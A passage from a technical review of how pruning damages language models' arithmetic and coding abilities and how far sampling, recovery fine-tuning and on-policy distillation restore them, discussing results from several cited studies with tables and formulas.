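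The effect was clearer after a heavier cut, in which the researchers removed seven of Qwen's layers (a quarter of the total), chosen by Block Influence. They scored the arithmetic problems both by the top-ranked digit and by the answer the model wrote freely. A separate test used 200 Python expressions, each missing its final closing bracket (round, square or curly).

| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Right digit ranked first | Written answer correct | Missing bracket supplied |
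|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 96% | 80% | 85% |
| seven layers removed | 37% | 22% | 40% |

If pruning had only made the first digit less accurate, written accuracy would have dropped in proportion, from 80% to about 31%. It dropped to 22%, so writing out the answer caused some further loss, but most of the loss was already present in the first token. Short fine-tuning raised the one-token score to 74%, still well below its level before pruning.

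The 40% score on brackets may be only slightly better than guessing, because a model that picked at random among the three kinds of bracket would be right about a third of the time. That depends on how often the model answered with a bracket at all.

The paper concludes that pruning damages arithmetic itself, not just the ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning. The one-token test is evidence that long chains aren't the only problem, but it doesn't show how highly the pruned model ranked the correct digit when it ranked another token first.

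### Answers the model can pick but not write

The strongest evidence that correct answers are only outranked by wrong ones comes from Wen and colleagues, but they studied unstructured pruning. Their results for Qwen3-8B may therefore not carry over to models that have lost whole neurons, heads or layers. They also didn't test arithmetic or code. Their questions came from TyDiQA, a multilingual set of short-answer questions, each preceded by a passage. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages because the same pruning damages some languages much more than others.

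They first kept only the questions that the unpruned model got right both when writing the answer and when choosing it from four options by likelihood. They then counted how many of these the pruned model could still choose correctly but no longer write. The share was 28% overall, ranging from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali, with 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic and 39% in Swahili. It was 39% for Mistral 7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

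Lucky guesses can't explain most of these cases. A model that had lost an answer would still guess the right option a quarter of the time, so three questions would fail in both formats for every one it guessed correctly. But few questions failed in both. The result also barely changed when Wen and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer.

When the pruned model could choose the right answer but not produce it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The median rank was 17 for questions the model had already failed before pruning. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that pruning moves the right answer's first token just below a few other tokens.

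Their own example shows why the rank needs careful reading. When the prompt asked when the Azores were discovered, the unpruned model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The grading program marked the second answer wrong because it checks for the wording of the reference answer, even though 1427 is in the 15th century. The first token of the reference answer ranked third, but that token is presumably "Around", so its rank doesn't measure whether the model could still produce the year. The prompt also included a passage, so a high rank may mean that the model can still copy from text it is given, which is a different ability from recalling a fact or working out a sum.

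Their search experiment is more convincing because it includes the unpruned model. On 100 questions per language, they compared the single greedy answer with ten random samples and with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step. Either method counts as a success if any of its answers is correct.

Pruning lowered accuracy with greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. With beam search, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. In Russian, the pruned model got 28% right with greedy decoding, 49% with beam search and 60% with ten samples.

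When greedy decoding failed, ten samples included the right answer 59% of the time in Swahili but only 12% of the time in Bengali and Telugu. The results also varied with model size. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning hurt multiple choice at least as much as written answers, which suggests the right answers were lost more than outranked by wrong ones.

Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped, shrinking the gap between the unpruned and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The weights didn't change, so whatever the example brought back was still in the model. Part of the benefit may be that the example showed what form of answer the grading program would accept.

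*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) offers a reason why pruning does less harm to a model's ability to choose among given answers than to its ability to write its own. It found that pruning leaves the model's internal vectors and its logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) fairly similar to the originals. Similar logits are usually enough to keep the best of four options ranked first, but they may not be enough when the model must pick each token from its whole vocabulary.

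### Sixty-four attempts at the same problem

Zhang and colleagues extended the argument from short answers to full solutions. They removed only four of the 36 layers from Qwen3-4B, milder pruning than in their main experiments, and sampled multiple attempts at each problem. The middle columns give the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | Unpruned model, one greedy answer |
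|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| MATH-500 | 17.7 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 89.4 |
| HumanEval | 2.7 | 8.4 | 20.1 | 75.0 |
| MBPP | 6.6 | 20.2 | 35.0 | 80.5 |

The pruned model scores higher on GSM8K with 64 attempts than the unpruned model does with one, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that correct solutions are "demoted, not erased". The comparison is uneven because the unpruned model would also improve with 64 attempts, so the pruned model should be compared with that score instead.

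GSM8K is also a lenient test of this claim because the grader checks only a number. If a model can't solve a problem but reaches the right number in 1% of its attempts, it has a 47% chance of getting credit within 64 attempts. HumanEval requires a program to pass a set of tests, which hardly ever happens by luck, and the gains there were much smaller. About 131 of its 164 problems remained unsolved after 64 attempts. If every problem had had the same 2.7% chance of being solved per attempt, 64 attempts would have solved 83% of them, so the successes must have come from a small group of problems.

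Failing 64 times doesn't prove that an ability is gone, either. Suppose the right token ranks second, with a probability of 0.3. If this happens at one point in the answer, about three attempts in ten should be correct. If it happens at ten points, as it might in a long program, only about one attempt in 170,000 will be correct.

In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) gave pruned and unpruned models the same number of attempts, with no fine-tuning. One of their models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model that Jha had pruned. The table shows its results on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition math problems, and on 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In the neuron rows, they removed the stated share of neurons from every expert.

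| Removed | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 2,048 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 69.6 | 96.7 | 54.8 | 84.2 |
| 30% of experts | 65.9 | 96.7 | 53.7 | 83.1 |
| 10% of neurons | 60.6 | 96.7 | 48.1 | 81.5 |
| 30% of neurons | 22.2 | 83.3 | 12.5 | 52.5 |
| 10% of layers | 48.1 | 93.3 | 35.0 | 69.5 |
| 30% of layers | 0.4 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27.1 |

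The unpruned model also gains a great deal from repeated sampling, so comparing many attempts by a pruned model with one attempt by the original exaggerates how much ability survives pruning. The row with 10% of layers removed is the closest to Zhang and colleagues' experiment because it removes four of 40 layers, although Song and Zheng chose the layers by their effect on perplexity. With equal attempts, that pruned model solved 97% as many AIME problems as the original and 83% as many programming problems. Light pruning mostly made correct answers rarer, while heavier pruning left many problems with no correct answer in the sample.

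A model is more likely to get a problem right by luck when it has 2,048 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so that many random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. Badly damaged models don't seem to benefit from this. With half its layers removed, the model finished 27,941 answers to the AIME problems, and two were right. A less damaged model can still reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. After losing a quarter of its experts, the model solved one problem once in 2,048 attempts, and Song and Zheng found that its derivation contained two errors, of +243 and −243, which cancelled out. That single answer added 3.3 points to the AIME score.

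### Does pruning make every problem harder by the same factor?

If pruning only made right answers rarer, it might lower the chance of success on every problem by a similar factor. Song and Zheng tested this with a simple model of the damage. Let $a$ be the pruned model's one-attempt accuracy divided by the original's, and let $c_q$ be the number of times the original solved problem $q$ in its full set of samples. If each of those successes survives pruning with probability $a$, the expected share of problems with at least one success is

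$$U = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left[1-(1-a)^{c_q}\right],$$

where $Q$ is the number of problems. A problem that the original solved 1,000 times would almost certainly keep some successes even if $a$ were 0.05.

The model with 75% of its experts removed fitted this prediction well, solving 96.7% of AIME problems against a predicted 95.2%. The model with 40% of its neurons removed solved only 63.3%, against a predicted 92.1%. This 28.8-point shortfall has a wide 95% interval, from 13 to 45 points, because there were only 30 problems. On LiveCodeBench the shortfall was 47 points, with an interval of 40 to 54. After neuron pruning, the model no longer solved some problems but still solved others. Of the 22 AIME problems that the original solved at least half the time, the pruned model solved only one that often.

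This looks like evidence of lost abilities, but compounding errors could also produce it, since they affect long solutions most. Song and Zheng took the LiveCodeBench problems that the original model had solved in every attempt and split them in half by the length of its answers. After they removed 30% of the neurons, accuracy was 65% on the half with shorter answers and 30% on the half with longer ones. Each half had only 14 problems, and the problems with longer answers may simply be harder, but the same pattern appeared on HumanEval+ and in a second model.

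A pruned model can still produce right answers but too rarely to be useful. To reach 90% of the original model's AIME coverage, the original needed 20 attempts per problem, while the model with 80% of its experts removed needed 1,319 and generated about 60 times as many tokens. Someone also has to pick out the right answer from the attempts. With 75% of the experts removed, at least one attempt was right on 29 of the 30 problems, but a majority vote among the attempts was right on only 20, compared with 27 for the original.

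### Second place or no place

The one-token test and the sampling experiments seem to conflict, but both can be correct. Suppose a pruned model gives the right digit a probability of 0.30 and a wrong digit 0.45. A test that counts only the top digit records a failure every time, yet ten samples would include the right digit at least once 97% of the time. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also measured how far the right digit's probability fell, but that doesn't establish whether the ability is gone. A right digit with a probability of 0.10 could be in second place behind a wrong one with 0.85, or the model could be giving all ten digits the same probability because it can't distinguish the right one.

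*ReCal* (2026) gives a rough picture of the damage token by token. The researchers fed the same text to a model before and after removing neurons. At each position they measured how far the pruned model's probabilities $q$ had moved from the original's $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The worst-affected fifth of the tokens accounted for about 82% of the total damage, or roughly 18 times as much per token as the rest. Pruning therefore concentrates its damage, as assumed in the example of the decisive tokens, but there is no evidence that the worst-affected tokens are the digits and brackets.

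With one pruning method, the average divergence in the worst fifth was 2.11. For a token that the original model was certain of, this would mean that the pruned model gave it a probability of about 12%. The pruned model would usually produce a different token, but would still produce this one in about one sample in eight. However, 2.11 is an average, so the divergence for individual tokens can be higher or lower, and divergence doesn't give the token's rank.

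The most direct test is to record the right digit's rank whenever it isn't first. This takes no further runs, because the model already computes a probability for all ten digits in the one-token test. If pruning had erased the answer, the nine digits below the top one would be in random order, and the right digit would rank second in about 11% of failures. If pruning had only made the answer less probable, the right digit would rank second far more often.

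A pruned model might also rank the right digit near the top because it still has a rough sense of the answer's size. Researchers could check this by comparing the ranks of digits equally far from the model's choice. If the model still has the exact answer, then in cases where the answer is 6 and it picks 7, it should rank 6 above 8 more often than not. The unpruned model's mistakes would provide a baseline. For longer solutions, researchers could feed both models a correct solution and record the rank each model gives every token, then have both generate the same number of solutions themselves. The ranks would show how many tokens were no longer ranked first after pruning and how far each had dropped, while the generated solutions would show whether the pruned model could still put a whole solution together.

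## Short fine-tuning on fixed text: what comes back and what does not

Most researchers fine-tune a pruned model only briefly, usually for one or two passes over a few thousand to about a hundred thousand example answers. The text is fixed, meaning that all the answers exist before training starts. Having the pruned model write its own training answers is a separate method.

Such a run needs little compute by the standards of language models. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores each frozen weight in four bits, and one 80-gigabyte graphics card was enough for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Jha repaired an 11-billion-parameter model in under three hours on a single desktop machine. In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) still count the need for repair among the drawbacks of structured pruning, since unstructured pruning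 loses little accuracy even without it. They also object that researchers usually decide what to remove without considering how well the remaining network will learn afterwards.

### Commonsense averages

Multiple-choice scores recover most easily. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pruned LLaMA-7B by 20% with the structured method SlimGPT, then compared several repair methods trained on Alpaca. They averaged scores over six of the usual commonsense tasks and RTE, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another.

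| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Seven-task average | RTE | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 5.68 | 60.0 | 66.8 | 75.3 |
| pruned by 20% | 7.46 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| pruned, then LoRA | 7.66 | 58.5 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| pruned, then RestoreLCC | 7.53 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

RestoreLCC, the paper's own method, brought the average almost back to its level before pruning. But pruning had lowered the average by only 2.5 points, and RTE alone accounted for more than 40% of the recovery. The repaired model answered 18 more of RTE's 277 questions correctly than the pruned model did. Accuracy on ARC-Easy didn't recover at all. Perplexity got slightly worse under both repairs, probably because training a model to answer instructions does little to help it continue Wikipedia articles.

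RestoreLCC is a strange kind of repair, and it says something about what the commonsense score needs. Feng and colleagues ran the same inputs through the original and the pruned model and recorded how the output of each attention head differed. A singular value decomposition of those differences gives a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$. Training then learns one number $\beta_i$ per direction, plus a free vector $b$, and adds the result to the head's output $z$:

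$$\tilde{z} = z + \sum_i \beta_i v_i + b.$$

Everything after $z$ is constant once training ends, so a head receives the same correction for every question. The correction can push the head's output back toward the range that later layers normally receive, or make certain answer words more likely, but it can't supply a missing fact needed for a particular question. When Feng and colleagues trained the corrections on BoolQ and translated three of them into tokens, most of the top tokens were forms of "yes" and "no".

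After fine-tuning, the pruned LLaMA-13B averaged 63.4, above the unpruned model's 62.6. It presumably learned something from Alpaca that the original was not trained on, so an unpruned LLaMA-13B given the same fine-tuning would be a fairer comparison.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *PASER*, tried to pick the training examples that a damaged model most needs. They sorted instructions into clusters by meaning and measured how far pruning had moved the model's next-token probabilities on each cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A cluster's share of the training budget $B$ is proportional to its average divergence $D_k$:

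$$n_k = \left\lfloor B\,\frac{D_k}{\sum_j D_j}\right\rfloor.$$

With a budget of 10,000 examples and three clusters scoring 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the third cluster would get 6,000. Within a cluster, PASER favors examples with a large divergence relative to their length and drops those that seem to conflict with examples already chosen.

After LLM-Pruner cut Llama 2 7B by 25%, fine-tuning on examples selected this way raised the seven-task average from 57.8 to 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the unpruned model. It also lowered perplexity from 20.3 to 16.4, compared with 12.6 for the unpruned model. The next-best selection method reached a task average of 58.7.

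Training on all of Alpaca gave an average of 35.6, no better than guessing, and a perplexity of 736. A failed training run seems a more likely cause than the irrelevant and conflicting examples that He and colleagues blame. Their explanation is hard to believe because Ma and colleagues had gained 2.5 points with nearly the same recipe on a similar model, and the full set also helped Llama 2 7B after pruning with SliceGPT. Elsewhere in the paper, training on the full set after LLM-Pruner raised Llama 2 7B by 11 points on MMLU and 9 on another question set, which a model reduced to guessing could not have done. The result on all of Alpaca therefore makes careful data selection look more necessary than it is.

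LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B are old models that had little arithmetic ability to lose, so most of what fine-tuning could restore was their commonsense average. He and colleagues report that their selection raised GSM8K from 44.3 to 49.4 and HumanEval pass@1 from 3.4 to 14.4 after pruning with LLM-Pruner. But they don't name the model in those tests or give its unpruned scores, so we can't tell how much of the loss they recovered. The model can't be Llama 2 7B, which scored far lower on GSM8K even before pruning.

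### Arithmetic and code after LoRA

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* tests recovery in the Qwen2.5 math and code models. After removing neurons, the researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA for two epochs, using the roughly 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set for the math models and 7,000 Python instruction examples for the code models. Each cell shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

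| Neurons removed | Math 7B | Math 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
| 25% | 82.9 → 86.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 59.8 → 78.0 | 22.0 → 43.3 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

At the 35% cut, fine-tuning recovered 59% of the performance the 7B code model had lost, and between 43% and 47% for the other three models. The paper instead reports each gain as a percentage of the pruned model's score, which makes the most damaged models appear to recover best. By that measure the 1.5B code model improved by 363%, but it still solved only half as many problems as the unpruned model.

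Code recovered better than arithmetic in the 7B models at every pruning level. At 25% pruning, the code model regained 71% of its lost performance and the math model 27%. The gap may be due to weaker fine-tuning, because the math models used a tenth of the code models' learning rate and half their LoRA rank, so these results don't establish that code is easier to restore.

After fine-tuning, the 1.5B code model scored 48.8, 50.6 and 51.2 with 5%, 10% and 15% of its neurons removed, so the extra pruning made no visible difference. One explanation is that this fine-tuning moves any version of the model, including the unpruned one, toward about 50%. If so, removing 15% of the neurons does not lower the score relative to an unpruned model with the same fine-tuning, and most of the remaining loss comes from the fine-tuning itself. The paper's results can't confirm or rule this out because its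 only baseline is the original model without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning removed most of the looping. The share of outputs that repeated themselves or never ended fell from 92% to 1.5% in the 1.5B code model at the 35% cut, and from 99.6% to 18% in the 7B math model. Learning to stop can't explain the math model's 16-point gain, because the grading program already gave credit for right answers followed by endless repetition. The code model still failed 69% of HumanEval even though it rarely looped, presumably because it wrote finished programs that didn't work.

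### Answers written by the unpruned model

The answers in a fine-tuning dataset usually come from a different model, whose wording and layout differ from those of the model being pruned. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones generated by the unpruned model. The pruned model, missing about a quarter of its layers, was then trained on these answers. The prompts came from Alpaca or from about 90,000 examples in Dolci, a newer instruction dataset.

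The table gives retention after removing layers by Block Influence and training on the rewritten Dolci answers. "Multiple choice" is an average of seven tasks, with MMLU in place of BoolQ.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |
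| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |

Mistral's 72% retention on MBPP+ means little, since the unpruned model solved only about 13% of the problems. In the other three models, retention on arithmetic and code stayed well below retention on multiple choice. Correcting for guessing narrows the gap but does not close it. Llama kept about 84% of its multiple-choice margin above chance, but its retention on the three arithmetic and code tests averaged 59%. For Qwen, the figures were about 63% and 34%.

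The paper reports that replacing Dolci's answers with rewritten ones raised Llama's average retention on the four generative tests from 32% to 63%. More than half of that gain came from summarization, where retention rose from 7% to 75%. An XSUM summary should be a single sentence, so a model that has learned to give long answers could score very badly even if it understood the article. On arithmetic and code alone, retention rose from 41% to 59%, which is still a large improvement for a change that needs no new prompts.

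The researchers tried a larger recovery fine-tune on Qwen to see whether it would restore the remaining lost performance. They also tried choosing the layers differently, removing one at a time and always picking the one whose removal lowered a benchmark score least. All four models below are missing seven layers.

| Layers chosen by | Training | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
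| Block Influence | QLoRA, about 90,000 answers | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% | 47% |
| Block Influence | every weight, same answers | 46% | 30% | 39% | 78% | 48% |
| Block Influence | QLoRA, 1 million answers | 54% | 41% | 26% | 72% | 48% |
| benchmark score | QLoRA, about 90,000 answers | 58% | 33% | 37% | 82% | 53% |

Ten times the training data raised GSM8K retention by 21 points and HumanEval+ by 13, but losses on MBPP+ and summaries offset these gains and left the average flat. That average is a poor basis for the paper's conclusion that neither QLoRA nor the size of the training set explains the gap. Training every weight also beat QLoRA on GSM8K by 13 points of retention, although the paper elsewhere treats the two as equivalent. For arithmetic, a better choice of layers helped slightly more than ten times the training data.

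The researchers then tested recovery under the conditions that should have favored it most. The unpruned models each generated eight solutions to every problem in GSM8K's training set, and the pruned models trained on about 54,000 of these, updating all their weights. On the GSM8K test, Qwen's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2% and Llama's from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 89.4% and 79.3% for their unpruned versions. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% unpruned. These are the best scores from each training run, so a checkpoint chosen in advance might do worse.

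The training solutions were 94% correct for Qwen and 86% correct for Llama, so incorrect solutions can't explain the shortfall in those two models. Only 43% of Mistral's were correct, so its failure is harder to interpret.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it generates itself, raised GSM8K retention further, from 33% to 42% for Qwen and from 40% to 61% for Mistral. Mistral's score held for about 1,500 training steps and then dropped sharply.

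Lighter pruning does less damage, but even light pruning can leave a model worse at code after fine-tuning. Llama with two of its 32 layers removed recovered to 93% of its original score on GSM8K, 81% on HumanEval+ and 73% on MBPP+. Removing the layers made text generation only about 13% faster.

### Instruction data or arithmetic problems?

Salim and colleagues recommend instruction-style data rather than arithmetic data for recovery. They fine-tuned pruned versions of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 1.5 million tokens of Alpaca (instructions), GSM8K's training set (arithmetic problems), or a mixture. They used distillation from a larger Gemma model, and the pruned model wrote part of the training text. Averaged over their tests, Alpaca added 1.0 point, the mixture 0.9 and GSM8K 0.5.

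The two kinds of fine-tuning data differ by half a point, mostly because of instruction following. In the model that lost half its units with GSM8K problems as the calibration text, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the IFEval score from 30.9 to 40.3 but lowered GSM8K from 19.6 to 17.7. Fine-tuning on GSM8K problems barely changed either score, giving 32.1 and 20.9. Alpaca did not improve IFEval when book text was the calibration text for the same amount of pruning.

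These results differ from those of the other trials, in which training on GSM8K problems raised arithmetic by 16 or even 60 points. The most likely reason is the amount of training. Salim and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, a twentieth of the rate in the full fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama described above. Each update used 256 examples, so at 100 to 200 tokens per example, 1.5 million tokens would allow only 30 to 60 updates, compared with nearly 18,000. In a separate trial, they used ordinary fine-tuning on fixed text at the same learning rate, and GSM8K scores changed by no more than 0.7 points in either direction. The training in these runs was probably too light to restore arithmetic, whatever data was used.

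A better argument for broad data comes from comparing two separate tables in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. A Llama model fine-tuned with QLoRA on rewritten Dolci answers scored 60.1% on GSM8K, while one fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions, with all weights trainable, peaked at 51.5%. Both had lost eight layers, chosen by the same kind of score. Mistral shows the same pattern, at about 18% against 11%, although its GSM8K run had lost one more layer. The runs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to data variety. They do show that full fine-tuning on GSM8K, the supposedly favorable setting, is not an upper limit on what short training can recover, although the paper relies on it as one.

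It is still unclear which recovery data works best for arithmetic. The evidence for instruction data is stronger for instruction following, because Ding and colleagues also found large IFEval gains when they replaced Alpaca with a better instruction set.

### When perplexity recovers and code does not

Jha's coding study shows how much the two measures can diverge during recovery fine-tuning. Jha deleted three-quarters of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this time choosing them by how much each contributed to coding text. The original model then answered about 2,000 calibration prompts, and Jha fine-tuned the pruned model on the 1,863 prompt-answer pairs that were short enough.

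| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, general chat | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| 75% of experts removed | 5.45 | 30.9 | 78.7 | 65.9 |
| after the repair | 4.85 | 9.4 | 84.1 | 68.5 |

The repaired model has better code perplexity than the original, but in tests of whether its programs work, it recovered about half of the score it had lost on HumanEval+ and less than a quarter on MBPP+. Jha warns against drawing any conclusion from the perplexity result, because the repaired model is the only one of the three that had trained on text resembling the test passages. Its low perplexity shows that the fine-tuning had an effect.

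The gains in working programs are modest but hard to attribute to leaked test questions. Jha searched the training exchanges for 13-word sequences that also occur in the benchmarks and found matches for eight HumanEval+ problems and one MBPP+ problem. Of the 43 problems that the repaired model newly solved, only one shared such a sequence with the calibration or training text. The repaired model also failed 24 problems that the pruned model had solved, so the repair did more than restore old answers.

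Jha's software could not attach LoRA to the experts, so the experts that remained after pruning did not change. Training changed only the router that assigns tokens to experts, the attention layers, and the one expert that is always active. The recovered performance must have come from using the remaining experts differently or from new learning in the shared parts. Martin and colleagues, whose work Jha cites, had found this kind of light fine-tuning insufficient for translation models, so the result may be specific to code.

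In the same study, Jha twice evaluated the unrepaired model by mistake, once because another program had pruned the saved file again and once because rounding erased the small updates. Both times, the scores matched the unrepaired model's to many decimal places. When recovery training appears to have had no effect, the first thing to check is whether the saved weights changed.

### Ability, answer format and the style of the test

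If a pruned model gains 20 points on GSM8K after fine-tuning, it may be doing more arithmetic correctly, it may only have gone back to writing its answer where the grading program looks for it, or it may have learned the phrasing and typical steps of GSM8K problems. Most of the trials above report only scores before and after fine-tuning, which aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Tests that leave no room for formatting errors give a better measure of whether ability came back. In the one-digit arithmetic test, rambling or a missing marker can't lower the score. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports an average accuracy over three model families of 72.5% before pruning, 29% after it, and 51.1% after training on the unpruned model's answers. Training restored about half of the lost accuracy, and very little of that gain can come from better formatting.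 The other half did not come back, even on problems this simple.

After the same fine-tuning, Qwen had regained 63% of its loss on single digits but only 21% of its loss on closing brackets, where its score rose from 40% to 49.5%. This difference suggests that training did more than restore a general tendency to answer short prompts, since that alone should have raised both scores by similar amounts.

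Sorting the wrong answers by cause also helps isolate the effect of format. In the sample of 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the repaired Qwen model, only six contained a correct result that the grader had missed or failed because of bad formatting. The model got about 71% of the problems wrong, so fixing every such case would raise its score from about 29% to 33%. Format therefore explains very little of the remaining loss. The researchers didn't sort the pruned model's errors before the repair, which would take little work, so format could still explain a good part of the recovery.

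A more direct check would be to train a copy of the pruned model on examples that teach only the format, such as long, properly laid-out solutions to problems that need only trivial sums. Any gain this copy shares with the normally fine-tuned model comes from learning the format. Giving the pruned model a few worked examples in the prompt, without training, would provide a rougher estimate.

The math models in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* trained on GSM8K's training set and were tested only on GSM8K's test set, so a fair amount of their 16- and 29-point gains at the 35% cut could come from learning the style of the test. The code models' gains are better evidence of recovery, because those models trained on general Python instructions and were tested on HumanEval. To check whether the math models learned more than style, researchers could keep the sums in the test questions and rewrite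 the stories around them, or use math problems from another source. If fine-tuning restored calculation, the gains should carry over to both.

These checks can't distinguish restoring an old ability from teaching a new one, so the unpruned model needs the same training as a control. Salim and colleagues included this control, and their unpruned model scored 72.3% on GSM8K before distillation and between 71.2% and 72.0% after it, so the original score is a fair target here. It may not be after heavier training. The 13B LLaMA model that outscored its original and the 1.5B code model that settled near 50% suggest that the right target can be higher or lower than the original score.

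## Distillation on the pruned model's own outputs

During training on fixed text, as in a perplexity test, a pruned model predicts each token from correct preceding tokens rather than from its own mistakes. When it writes "32 × 6 = 364" in its own solution, it has to continue from a wrong product. The worked solutions in a training set rarely contain such errors, so the model gets little practice continuing after them.

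The loss on fixed text can therefore fall while the outputs stay useless. In *TAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the neurons from 1.5-billion-parameter agents that buy products on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They then trained the pruned agents on the original agent's recorded responses. The divergence between the pruned and original agents' probabilities fell by about 84%, yet 87% to 93% of the pruned agents' steps still contained a malformed action.

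On-policy distillation trains the pruned model on text that it writes itself:

1. The pruned model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The unpruned model reads each answer and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. An update moves the pruned model's probabilities toward those of the unpruned model.
4. The updated model writes answers to the next prompts, so the training text changes as the model does.

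The method needs prompts but no correct answers. In ShortOPD, the version that Zhang and colleagues developed for pruned models, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D(p_1,q_1)+D(p_2,q_2)+\dots+D(p_n,q_n)}{n}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in an answer that the pruned model wrote, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the unpruned and pruned models' probabilities for token $t$, given the prompt and the answer so far. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts and answers. In words, the loss is the average distance between the two models' next-token probabilities, taken over every token of the pruned model's own answers. The distance is a Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a single position, with $m=(p+q)/2$ and $i$ running over the vocabulary, it is

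$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

If the unpruned model assigns probability 0.9 to the right digit and 0.1 to a wrong one, while the pruned model assigns them 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is about 0.2. The distance is at most log 2, or about 0.69, so a single token can't dominate an update even if the two models' predictions for it don't overlap at all.

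In the chicken problem, the unpruned model would give most of the probability after "32 × 6 =" to the digit 1, so training would push the pruned model away from 3. After "364", the pruned model learns to continue from the mistake as the unpruned model would, and that continuation isn't always good. *Less is More* (2026) measured this effect with two unpruned models, a teacher and a weaker student. Once the teacher had to continue from about 300 tokens of the student's text, it solved no more problems than the student did.

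### Loops that look like agreement

Badly damaged models often write text that is of little use for training. Zhang and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to a Qwen3-4B-Instruct model with nine layers removed, limiting each answer to 2,048 tokens. Early in training, 55% to 75% of the answers ended in a loop.

Once a text reads "step step step step", the unpruned model also predicts "step". The average distance between the two models was 0.0014 on repeated tokens, compared with 0.051 on ordinary ones. When the models nearly agree, the gradient on the raw score of token $i$ is about $(q_i-p_i)/4$, so the pruned model learns almost nothing from a loop that both models predict. The loss was lowest when the answers were worst, and it rose to its usual level only after about 80 updates, as looping became rarer.

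Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found the same false agreement in students that had not been pruned. Repeating a phrase sixteen times lowered the divergence from the teacher 63-fold, and the teacher continued the student's loops in 93% of cases. Training raised the share of answers that looped from 17% to 48%. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) reports that repeated tokens earn larger rewards than ordinary ones under the kind of loss Yu and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues used a different loss, and their teacher was the student's original, unpruned model. Either difference could explain why looping declined in their run.

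ShortOPD deals with the wasted text by changing the length limit during training. A detector checks the last 512 tokens of each answer for cycles of one to ten tokens. The program then keeps running averages of three quantities: the share of answers that loop ($r$), the share that reach the limit without looping ($f$), and the usable length before any loop ($L$). From the current limit $H$ it computes a target:

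$$H^{*}=\begin{cases}\min(H,\,1.15\,L) & \text{if } r>0.45,\\ 1.25\,H & \text{if } r<0.20 \text{ and } f>0.10,\\ H & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

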